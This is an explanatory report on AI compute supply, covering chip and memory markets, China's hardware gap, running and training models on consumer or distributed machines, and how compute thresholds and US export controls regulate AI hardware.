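TSMC earned a record 72.5% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) puts Samsung at 5.9% and China's SMIC at 5.4%. These shares include simple chips, and TSMC's share of the most advanced ones is probably higher. Foundries label each generation of their process in nanometres (nm), and smaller numbers mean denser circuits. TSMC's 3 nm and 5/4 nm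 lines were full that quarter, according to 金融界's *2026年第二季全球前十大晶圆代工产值环比增长11.5%再创新高* (2026).

HBM comes almost entirely from three companies. In the second quarter, SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*). SK Hynix had held 64% a year earlier. The investment firm Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*), but this estimate is rough because it is based on regional export statistics.

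A packaging plant then mounts the processor and the HBM on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with thousands of fine wires running between them. Most leading accelerators use TSMC's version, called CoWoS. In July, TSMC's chief executive described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Intel sells a competing method, EMIB. TSMC is expanding, and its CoWoS output will reportedly reach at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*), but the necessary equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive.

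Epoch AI estimates that the four big American designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies. They could outbid phone makers for more dies, but for HBM and packaging they could only bid against one another, so total output could not rise until somebody built more capacity. Epoch AI expects dies to become scarcer too as AI chips move to 3 nm. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that by September 2026 TSMC was short of 3 nm, 2 nm and CoWoS capacity, and that Nvidia and Apple had most of that capacity.

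Being able to pay for components does not guarantee getting them. I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* reports that Nvidia noticed the shortage early and reserved wafers, packaging, HBM and even circuit-board materials, while Google was late in securing some components.

The finished accelerators still need a network. Nvidia and Broadcom make most of the switch chips that direct traffic between accelerators, and Huawei makes its own.

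### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory accounted for 63% of what the big designers spent on chip components at the end of 2025, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Processor dies made up only 13–14%.

In 2026 the shortage spread from HBM to ordinary memory. Global revenue from DRAM, the type of memory used in both PCs and HBM, was 369% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, although manufacturers shipped only about 4% more of it (凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), citing the research firm Counterpoint). The average price per bit therefore rose about 4.5-fold, to roughly $15 per gigabyte, and prices rose faster for ordinary memory than for HBM. Counterpoint attributes this to AI agents, which need more conventional processors beside the GPUs, and those processors need their own memory.

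The same manufacturers make both HBM and ordinary memory. When its newest HBM ran late, SK Hynix switched some capacity to ordinary memory. Gaming PC buyers therefore compete with AI companies for factory space. Counterpoint doesn't expect the main new factories to open until 2028. Prices will rise more slowly in the meantime, partly because long-term contracts cap them for about half of all purchases, according to 박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*.

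### Renting, building or designing

The table compares the cost of three ways to get hardware. The rental figures assume $2 per hour for an H100-class chip and cover only the final training run, not research or failed experiments.

| Route | Example | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | DeepSeek-V3's training run, 2.66 million chip-hours | $5 million |
| Rent | A run as large as Grok 4's, at 40% of rated speed | $700 million |
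| Build | Huawei's Horinger site, 170 megawatts | $6.4 billion |
| Build | 1 gigawatt at the same cost per megawatt | $38 billion |
| Design | A complex chip on a 28 nm process | $50 million |
| Design | A complex chip on a 5 nm process | $540 million |

A university or startup could afford the cheapest of these. A training run of Grok 4's size is harder even for a rich buyer, who would need about 160,000 H100s at once for three months. The Horinger cost comes from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, and an American site with different chips could have a higher or lower cost per megawatt.

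The leading laboratories mostly reserve capacity years ahead. Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 lists about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at the company's third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. Renting capacity only when it is needed can cost a lot. Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

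Reserving capacity carries the opposite risk. Dettmers argues that if better research improves models more than scaling does, hardware "becomes a liability and not an asset". But a laboratory that stops buying hardware soon falls behind. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that this capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so a cluster that stays the same size loses about 70% of its share of the total in a year.

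The chip-design costs are widely quoted estimates from the consultancy International Business Strategies, and a simple chip can cost far less to design. A $540 million design cost comes to about $92 per chip if spread over the 5.9 million chips Nvidia is expected to produce in 2026. For a special cluster of 1,000 chips, it comes to $540,000 per chip, over 13 times the price of Nvidia's B300. Even so, the design would add less than 2% to the cost of a gigawatt site. A company that can afford a frontier cluster can afford to design a new chip for it, though it would usually have to wait two or three years for the chip.

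### Would special machines need the same factories?

If AGI needed exotic hardware, the number of possible builders would depend partly on which factories could make that hardware. The table lists some existing examples, including two conventional chips that don't use HBM.

| Design | Who makes the processor | Needs HBM? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPU or Google TPU | TSMC, on advanced processes | Yes |
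| Cerebras wafer | TSMC, 5 nm | No |
| Groq's first chip | GlobalFoundries, 14 nm | No |
| Intel's Loihi 2 | Intel, on an advanced process | No |
| SpiNNaker2 | GlobalFoundries, 22 nm | No |

Cerebras still depends on TSMC to make its chips, and Loihi 2 is made by Intel, one of the few other companies with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. A newcomer whose design needed such advanced manufacturing would compete with Nvidia and Apple for capacity, probably with a much smaller order. If AGI required special hardware of this kind, fewer organizations could build it.

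SpiNNaker2 could widen the range of companies able to make the hardware, because several foundries can make chips at or near 22 nm, the process it uses. They include UMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China, which would not need the machines it is barred from buying. But chips made with older processes store less data. Each SpiNNaker2 chip holds 20 megabytes, so storing one byte for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses would take 5 million chips, about 70 times as many as SpiNNaker2's makers have built.

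Older factories could make the light-handling parts of optical computers. Tower Semiconductor, only the seventh-largest foundry, increased its revenue by 11% in the second quarter of 2026, which 金融界 attributes to chips for optical links in AI data centres. But an optical computer would still need electronic memory. Processing-in-memory and high-bandwidth flash would also leave the established memory manufacturers in control, since they have the factories and the know-how.

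Patel and Singh judge that neuromorphic and optical computers are not yet ready for production at the scale of frontier models. Few groups could build the first ones, because they would need rare expertise as well as a factory. If a successful design used an old manufacturing process and others managed to copy it, more countries could eventually make it than can make a Rubin GPU.

### How far behind is China?

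Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its size from satellite images. They inferred how much power the buildings could handle from the cooling equipment, and which chips were probably inside from Huawei's chip sales. Their estimate was about 113,000 Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

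That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's Tennessee site and the world's largest. By this comparison, Colossus 2 is equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s, more than the earlier figure of about 700,000 for the largest known site. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The Chinese developer Z.ai has reportedly finished a 1-gigawatt site that uses only Chinese chips, but had switched on only part of it by July, according to James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*.

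Horinger is still large enough to train a strong model. If all its chips worked on one run for three months at 40% of their rated speed, they would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half as much as Grok 4's training run. They could repeat DeepSeek-V3's run in just over a day. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so training would probably take longer. The gap in computing power has more effect on how many experiments Chinese laboratories can run, and how many users or AI agents they can serve, than on whether they can train a strong model.

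China is much closer to the United States in data centre capacity than in chip production. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China, compared with 56 in the United States. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's output will be equivalent to 23 million H100s. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has put off selling its chips worldwide. China has also drafted a $295 billion plan for a national network of data centres in which 80% of the chips would be Chinese. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, warns that Chinese factories may not be able to supply them.

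High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is China's main bottleneck. American export controls limit what China can buy, and its own manufacturers are only beginning to produce HBM in volume. About half of Huawei's 2026 accelerators use slower memory instead, and many of the rest rely on stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Epoch AI calculates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. SMIC's best process also fits only half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips, and China is unlikely to have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030.

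Huawei's chips compare better on memory bandwidth. The Ascend 950DT, due in late 2026, reads its memory at 4 TB/s, half as fast as Nvidia's B300. If it costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it would also be half the price, so the two would offer equal bandwidth per dollar. The B300 would still offer 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, but decode leaves most of that capacity unused.

This makes Chinese chips more competitive for running models than for training them. Dettmers already considered Ascend chips good enough to run them in 2025. In December 2026, DeepSeek said Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

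### Why large operators can run models more cheaply

Batching lowers the cost per user as the number of users grows. In the earlier B200 example, a single user gets 160 tokens per second, which works out to about $7 per million tokens if the chip costs $4 an hour. A full batch of 625 users with short contexts lowers that to about one cent per million tokens.

If each person needs ten minutes of generated text a day, spread evenly around the clock, keeping 625 requests running at once takes 90,000 people. A mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek-V3 needs about 32 times as many users, or nearly 3 million. A popular chatbot has that many, but a hospital or university has too few.

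Long contexts greatly reduce this advantage. With contexts of 100,000 tokens, the chip has room for 20 users, who pay about $1.30 per million tokens, compared with $8 for one user alone. Spreading the weights over more chips would make room for more users, but the chips would still have to read 7 GB of context for each user, so sharing could never cut the cost by more than a factor of about eight. AI agents tend to have long contexts, so large operators may have a smaller advantage in running them than in running chatbots. A company running hundreds of agents day and night can also fill a batch without outside customers.

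Dettmers accepts that large operators have this advantage today, and thinks it explains why freely downloadable models have had less impact than people expected. An efficient deployment needs enough GPUs to hide network delays behind useful work and divide up the stored contexts, and many users to keep those GPUs busy. But he writes that "this problem can be solved with software". The leading open-source programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, are designed for large deployments, and he expects better software to make small deployments just as efficient. He thinks the big laboratories' infrastructure advantage "might vanish overnight".

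Software could reduce the number of GPUs and users that an efficient service needs. It would help much less for someone running a large model alone, because they have nobody to share the cost of reading the weights. Speculative decoding, for example, would roughly halve that person's cost to $3.50 per million tokens, which is still hundreds of times what users pay in a full batch with short contexts.

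## Could a general AI run or be trained on ordinary machines?

A good gaming PC can run models about as capable as the best ones from roughly a year earlier. If AGI first appears on a GPU cluster and this pattern holds, a version for home computers could follow soon. Training is much harder to move out of the data centre. Several groups have trained language models on computers joined only by the internet, but the largest of these training runs used about a thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4.

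### How far behind is a gaming PC?

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

How far open models lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimates the lag at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Open models therefore probably look closer than they are, partly because of training towards public tests. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed lags of 6 to 7 months in cyber abilities and about 7 months in reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

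Most of the leading open-weight models are far too big for a home computer. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, they take up 1,400 GB, enough to fill the memory of 44 RTX 5090 gaming cards. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models that fit on one such card lagged the frontier by 6 to 12 months. It warned that the lag in real use may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

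A more recent comparison gives a similar result. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash has 35 billion weights, which take up 17.5 GB at 4 bits. It scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's index in February 2026, eleven months after Gemini 2.5 Pro, then at the frontier, reached 144.6. Given the margin of error on Qwen's score, the lag could be anywhere from about 3 to 14 months. The score is for the version Alibaba hosts, and a 4-bit copy at home might do slightly worse.

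An AGI might not follow this schedule. Home users depend on somebody publishing the weights, and a company that built an AGI might keep them secret.

### How models get smaller

Distillation can improve a small model by training it on a larger model's answers. Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. DeepSeek trained a model of the same family and size on the output of its much larger R1, and that model scored 62%. It needs no more memory than the original, but it takes longer on each question because it writes out long chains of reasoning.

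Storing a model's weights at lower precision reduces the memory they take up. A model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 GB at 16 bits per weight and 16 GB at 4 bits, so only the 4-bit version fits on a gaming card. Further savings are limited, because going from 4 bits to 1 would shrink the weights by at most another factor of four, and the model loses more accuracy as precision drops.

Better data and training methods also let a small model match a large one. GPT-4, which had about 1.8 trillion weights by Epoch AI's estimate, scored 31% on GPQA Diamond in June 2023. Two years later, a distilled model with 8 billion weights scored 61%. Epoch AI calculates that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. The price of running a model at a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, according to *The Price of Progress*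 (2025), though competition and better chips account for part of that.

A distilled model learns from a larger one, so the success of small distilled models doesn't show that anyone could have built them without a cluster. A developer can also make distillation harder by hiding its model's reasoning.

### What a gaming card still cannot do

An RTX 5090's 32 GB of memory can hold 64 billion 4-bit weights if it stores nothing else. 32 GB is less than a third of Byrnes's upper limit on how much a brain stores.

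The card reads memory at 1.8 TB/s, so a model that uses 32 billion 4-bit weights for every token can produce at most about 110 tokens per second for one user. A mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3 billion weights per token could in theory reach 1,200.

Software can keep the rest of a larger model in the PC's ordinary memory or on its solid-state drive, but both are much slower. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights per token, or 18.5 GB at 4 bits each. Ordinary desktop memory delivers about 0.1 TB/s, which allows five tokens per second. A fast drive delivers about a tenth of that, which allows one token every two seconds. A billion tokens of reasoning would take six years from memory and nearly sixty from the drive.

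Owners can also link several machines. *Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026) describes software that splits a model across whatever computers a group already has, and NVIDIA (2026) describes running "frontier-class" models on eight of its DGX Spark desktop machines. Each Spark has 128 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 0.27 TB/s. Together the eight have 32 times the memory of an RTX 5090 but only about 1.2 times its bandwidth, so they can hold a very large model but can't run it very fast.

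A home computer also cannot run many copies of a large model. Even if a gaming PC could hold the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem and run it at full speed, one agent would need about a century to do as much work as the original 10,000 agents did.

### Training with rare updates

Ordinary data parallelism, in which all the sites combine their gradients after every step, is too slow to be practical over the internet. For a model with 100 billion weights, a gradient at two bytes per weight takes up 200 GB (1.6 trillion bits), which takes 1,600 seconds to send over a connection of 1 gigabit per second. If the computers take 10 seconds to calculate each step, they are idle more than 99% of the time. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way would take about 5,000 years at 60 megabits per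 second, a typical home upload speed.

Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, lets the sites share much less often. All of them start with the same weights, and each trains alone on its own data for up to 500 steps. Each site then subtracts its new weights from the old ones to find its total change, and the sites average these changes:

shared update = average over all sites of (weights before − weights after)

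The sites treat this average as a gradient and use it to adjust the shared weights. They also add momentum, so each round continues partly in the direction of earlier rounds. This works much better than simply averaging the weights, as Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) recall in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*.

In the example, 500 steps take 5,000 seconds. If the sites compress their updates to 4 bits per weight, each update is 50 GB and takes 400 seconds to send, so the computers are idle about 7% of the time. But at 60 megabits per second, each update would take 6,700 seconds to send, longer than the training between updates.

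The models at different sites diverge while they train separately, which makes learning less efficient. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training computation by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a single cluster to get the same result.

A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends one part of the model at a time while training continues. The sites still have to keep pace, so a slow or broken one holds up the rest. In Decoupled DiLoCo, a central program merges whatever updates have arrived and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used this method to train a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In tests with Gemma 4 models, the method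 averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training.

Those sites were data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that spread a training run over several of their own sites from communities that train over the internet with no central control. The companies do this mainly for practical reasons, such as access to power. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives the example of a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites, which would avoid having to find that much power in one place.

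### Training with strangers

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest finished community training run, in which about 20 participants at a time trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens. After every 30 steps, each participant divided its changes to the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest from each block. Each change sent took 2 bits for its size and 12 for its position, making the update 146 times smaller than one with 32 bits for every weight. Participants saved the changes they left out and added them to later updates so that small changes weren't lost.

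Anyone could join, so the organisers had to guard against useless or hostile updates. A checking program tested whether a participant's update reduced the model's error on a small sample of text. It also compared how much the update improved the model on the participant's assigned text and on other text, to catch people who copied someone else's work. The system paid contributors through a blockchain.

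Each round had 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of sharing updates, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. But at the paper's stated speed of 500 megabits per second, a participant would need ten minutes to download 19 updates of about 2 GB each. The 70 seconds would fit if the paper's speeds were in megabytes per second, which would make them eight times faster, so the run may have needed better connections than the paper suggests.

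The finished model did about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with Llama's 65.6%, but did worse on several tests of common sense. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of the newsletter Import AI, describes the finished model as one people would have enjoyed in 2023 or 2024 but "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

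### Splitting the model among home computers

Covenant-72B was not trained on ordinary computers. Training with the usual methods takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the computer stores gradients and running averages as well as the weights. A model with 72 billion weights therefore needs about 1.15 TB, while a gaming card has enough memory to train only 2 billion weights. Each participant had to supply at least eight B200 GPUs, which together rent for about $50 an hour.

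Home computers can take part in training through pipeline parallelism, in which each holds only a few of the model's layers, but they must then exchange data throughout every step. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that a compression method cut each transfer from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes. At that run's median upload speed, each transfer took about 0.02 seconds instead of 1.3.

In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) used this approach to train Pluralis-8B, mostly on consumer GPUs. They divided the model into seven stages, and software routed each batch through one working computer per stage. Over 40 days, 330 contributors' machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The system got 63% as much training from each unit of computing power as an H100 cluster would have. No participant had the whole model, though the company's servers controlled who could join and saved copies of the weights.

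This was a small amount of computation for so many machines. Nineteen H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could have done the same training in the same time, for about $36,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

### The largest runs so far

The table compares training runs over the internet with two centralised ones. The efficiency figures in the last column are not all comparable because the developers did not all report the same measure.

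| Run | Weights | Tokens | Training FLOP | Hardware | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | up to 112 H100s | computing 82% of the time |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | internet | not given |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | about 160 B200s | computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 machines, mostly consumer GPUs | 63% of an H100 cluster's |
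| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 A100s | 65% of a data centre's speed |
| Marin (planned total) | 535 billion, 23 billion in use | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | donated cluster | not given |
| Grok 4 | not published | not published | 5 × 10²⁶ | xAI cluster | not given |

Orion-100B was a test of the system, and Cruz's team stopped it after two days to save money. At 9,000 tokens per second, training on the 2 trillion tokens that the Chinchilla rule recommends for a model this size would take seven years. The 65% figure leaves out the time spent merging copies of the model, and including it would lower the figure to about 53%. Another developer, 0G, reports training a model with 107 billion weights in 2025, also as a demonstration.

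Marin is training a model on an ordinary cluster, using GPU time donated by a foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced the run in September. The run is planned to use five times as much computation as Covenant-72B's.

### Could volunteers catch up?

Epoch AI found that the compute used in training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen in the 2020s, because finding enough computers is a bigger obstacle than bandwidth. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, enough for a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The roughly $30 billion that Bitcoin miners have spent on equipment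 would buy enough AI hardware for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but the miners were investing for profit.

Judging by the runs of 2026, growth in the compute used for training over the internet appears to have slowed. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the largest such runs at between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and Covenant-72B is still within that range.

However, volunteers may not need as much computation as frontier developers to match recent frontier models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index in January 2026 than Grok 4 had six months earlier. Kimi K2.5's training took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 12 times Covenant-72B's total and about 1/86 of the estimate for Grok 4, though the Grok 4 figure is speculative. Later developers can use better methods and data, and sometimes the answers of earlier models. This also makes a fixed legal limit on training FLOP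 less effective over time.

A single RTX 5090 running at 40% of its rated speed would take about 2,200 years to do as much arithmetic as Kimi K2.5's training. Ten thousand of them would take 80 days, or about four months at Pluralis-8B's efficiency. This assumes the method still works at a much larger scale. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion weights, so each copy would need 16 TB of memory during training, spread over 500 gaming cards, whereas Orion-100B divided its model among only 16.

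Reinforcement learning may suit home computers better, because most of them would only need to run the model. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect collected attempts at problems from more than 800 machines and used those attempts to improve a model with 32 billion weights. The machines producing attempts did four times as much computation as those updating the weights. A community could therefore improve a published model without first matching the cost of its pretraining.

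### How low could the floor go?

All these estimates assume something like today's neural networks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, has guessed that a home computer from 1995 could run a human-level AGI written by people. He thinks a superintelligent programmer could fit one on a 286, a processor from 1982. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, a forum post from about 2023, quotes these guesses without any supporting calculation. The two figures differ only in who writes the program, so they are guesses about how much software could improve.

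A typical home computer of 1995 had 8 to 16 megabytes of memory. Sixteen megabytes can hold a neural network of 32 million 4-bit weights, 1/250 the size of the 8-billion-weight model that scored 61% on GPQA Diamond. An AGI could store more knowledge on the hard disk, or start with little and learn as it ran, but nobody has shown a design that would do this.

The forum post ranks machines by how likely they are to be able to run a dangerous AGI.

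| Machine | Memory | FLOP/s | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64 | 64 kilobytes | 25,000 | almost certainly safe | a 20,000-word vocabulary does not fit |
| Cray-1 | 8 megabytes | 160 million | probably safe | nobody has built AGI on one in nearly 50 years |
| Raspberry Pi 4B | 4 GB | 13.5 billion | unknown | runs some language models |
| IBM's Watson | 16 TB | 80 trillion | probably dangerous | could supposedly train Google's LaMDA within a year |
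| Top-10 supercomputer | 1,000 TB | 6 × 10¹⁶ | almost certainly dangerous | three times an estimate for the brain |

The argument that a machine could not run a general AI is strongest for the Commodore 64, because a program cannot use words it has no room to store. Yudkowsky had in mind a machine roughly like the Cray-1, whose power desktop computers reached in the late 1990s. Fifty years without an AGI is weak evidence against his guess that such a machine could run one. For most of that time, researchers had not discovered the methods behind today's language models, and they may still be missing better ones.

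The post's argument about Watson greatly understates the computing power used to train LaMDA. It gives the training speed as 123 trillion FLOP/s, but that is the speed of one chip, and Google used 1,024 of them for 57.7 days. Watson would have needed more than a century to train LaMDA. It could still have run the trained model, so the conclusion holds if the concern is running a finished AGI.

The newer 8-billion-weight model takes up 4.1 GB at 4 bits per weight, so it would barely fit in the Raspberry Pi's memory. At 13.5 billion FLOP/s, the Pi could produce at most about 0.8 tokens per second.

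The supercomputer is about 2.4 trillion times as fast as the Commodore 64, and the post makes confident claims only about those two machines. It suggests narrowing the gap by finding the smallest computers that can play chess or Go at expert level. Such experiments could show that a task needs less hardware than people thought, but not that it needs more, because a failure might only mean that nobody has found the right program.

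## How do present rules measure and control AI hardware?

The European Union and California use the amount of computation used in training to decide which AI developers have extra duties. The United States restricts chip exports based on the chips' arithmetic speed and, increasingly, their memory. Officials designed these rules for GPU clusters, so the rules would work less well for some other kinds of machine.

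Sastry and colleagues set out the case for regulating hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Large-scale training needs thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity, so it is hard to hide. A government can keep chips from a buyer, but it can hardly stop people from copying data, algorithms or a finished model. Officials can also count chips and measure their speed. The supply chain for these chips depends on a few firms.

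Later work supports the case for large sites but suggests that it will weaken with time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10,000 H100s today would need only 100 in a little over four years.

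### Thresholds on training

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers above that threshold must report critical safety incidents, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish their safety plans. Neither law requires developers to get permission to train a model.

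A compute threshold is easy to apply before anyone knows what a model can do, but it measures ability poorly. Kimi K2.5, which slightly outscored Grok 4, falls below both thresholds. Anthropic says most of its 2026 Claude models fall below California's threshold too. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls sixfold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about 15 months. Sara Hooker, who wrote *The Hardware Lottery*, has argued that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for fixed thresholds to work well. The EU's rules partly address this by letting the Commission change the threshold and designate individual models below it.

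Under these laws, a FLOP on a wafer-scale chip counts the same as a FLOP on a GPU. Spreading a training run across many sites doesn't change its total FLOPs either, but if anyone can join the run, as with Covenant-72B, it may be unclear who has to report it.

Rules that count operations are harder to apply to neuromorphic machines, which save energy by skipping operations, because a developer could count the skipped operations or leave them out. California's law includes integer operations, which makes it easier to apply to chips that don't use floating-point numbers. An analogue computer may have no separate operations to count.

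The thresholds might also be far too high for a brain-like learner. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a human brain does about 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP in 30 years, less than a tenth of the EU threshold. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person could reach adult ability without coming near either threshold. This comparison leaves out whatever evolution contributed to the brain's starting state, which a developer might need extra computation to reproduce.

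### Why the United States added memory to its export rules

American export rules measure a chip's arithmetic by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 989 × 16, or 15,824. Multiplying by the number of bits stops a chip from scoring higher just because it uses shorter numbers.

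The US export rules of October 2022 restricted a chip only if it both had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB per second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and worked around the slower links in software.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by dropping the interconnect test, so a TPP of at least 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls. The Bureau also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have replaced one large chip with several small, efficient ones. The controls now also covered data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density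 of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. Its TPP of 2,368 and density of 2.9 are just under the thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2. The H20 has 85% less arithmetic throughput than the H100 but more memory and bandwidth. The last two rows of the table apply the earlier formulas for decode and prefill to a model that uses 50 billion one-byte weights per token.

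| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (trillion FLOP/s) | 148 | 989 |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,824 |
| Performance density | 2.9 | 19.4 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| Fastest decode for one user | 80 tokens/s | 67 tokens/s |
| Time to read a 10,000-token prompt | 3.4 s | 0.5 s |

The H20 was less than a sixth as powerful as an H100 by the government's measure, yet it could generate an answer for a single user about 20% faster. The H100 is much better for large batches with short contexts. The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at about 295, so a fully loaded H100 produces nearly seven times as many tokens as a fully loaded H20. Long contexts favour the H20, because reading each user's stored context takes memory bandwidth, which the H20 has more of. The H20 is therefore a poor choice for pretraining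 but a good one for running AI agents and for the decoding that takes up much of reinforcement learning.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) began to restrict high-bandwidth memory (HBM) itself. It cited the memory bottleneck and the dependence of China's own AI chips on imported HBM. The rule covers HBM with a bandwidth of more than 2 GB per second per square millimetre of footprint. A stack of about 110 square millimetres reaches that limit at 220 GB per second, while the HBM4 standard allows about 2,000 GB per second. The Bureau limited bandwidth density because buyers could have avoided a limit on each stack's total bandwidth by using more, smaller stacks.

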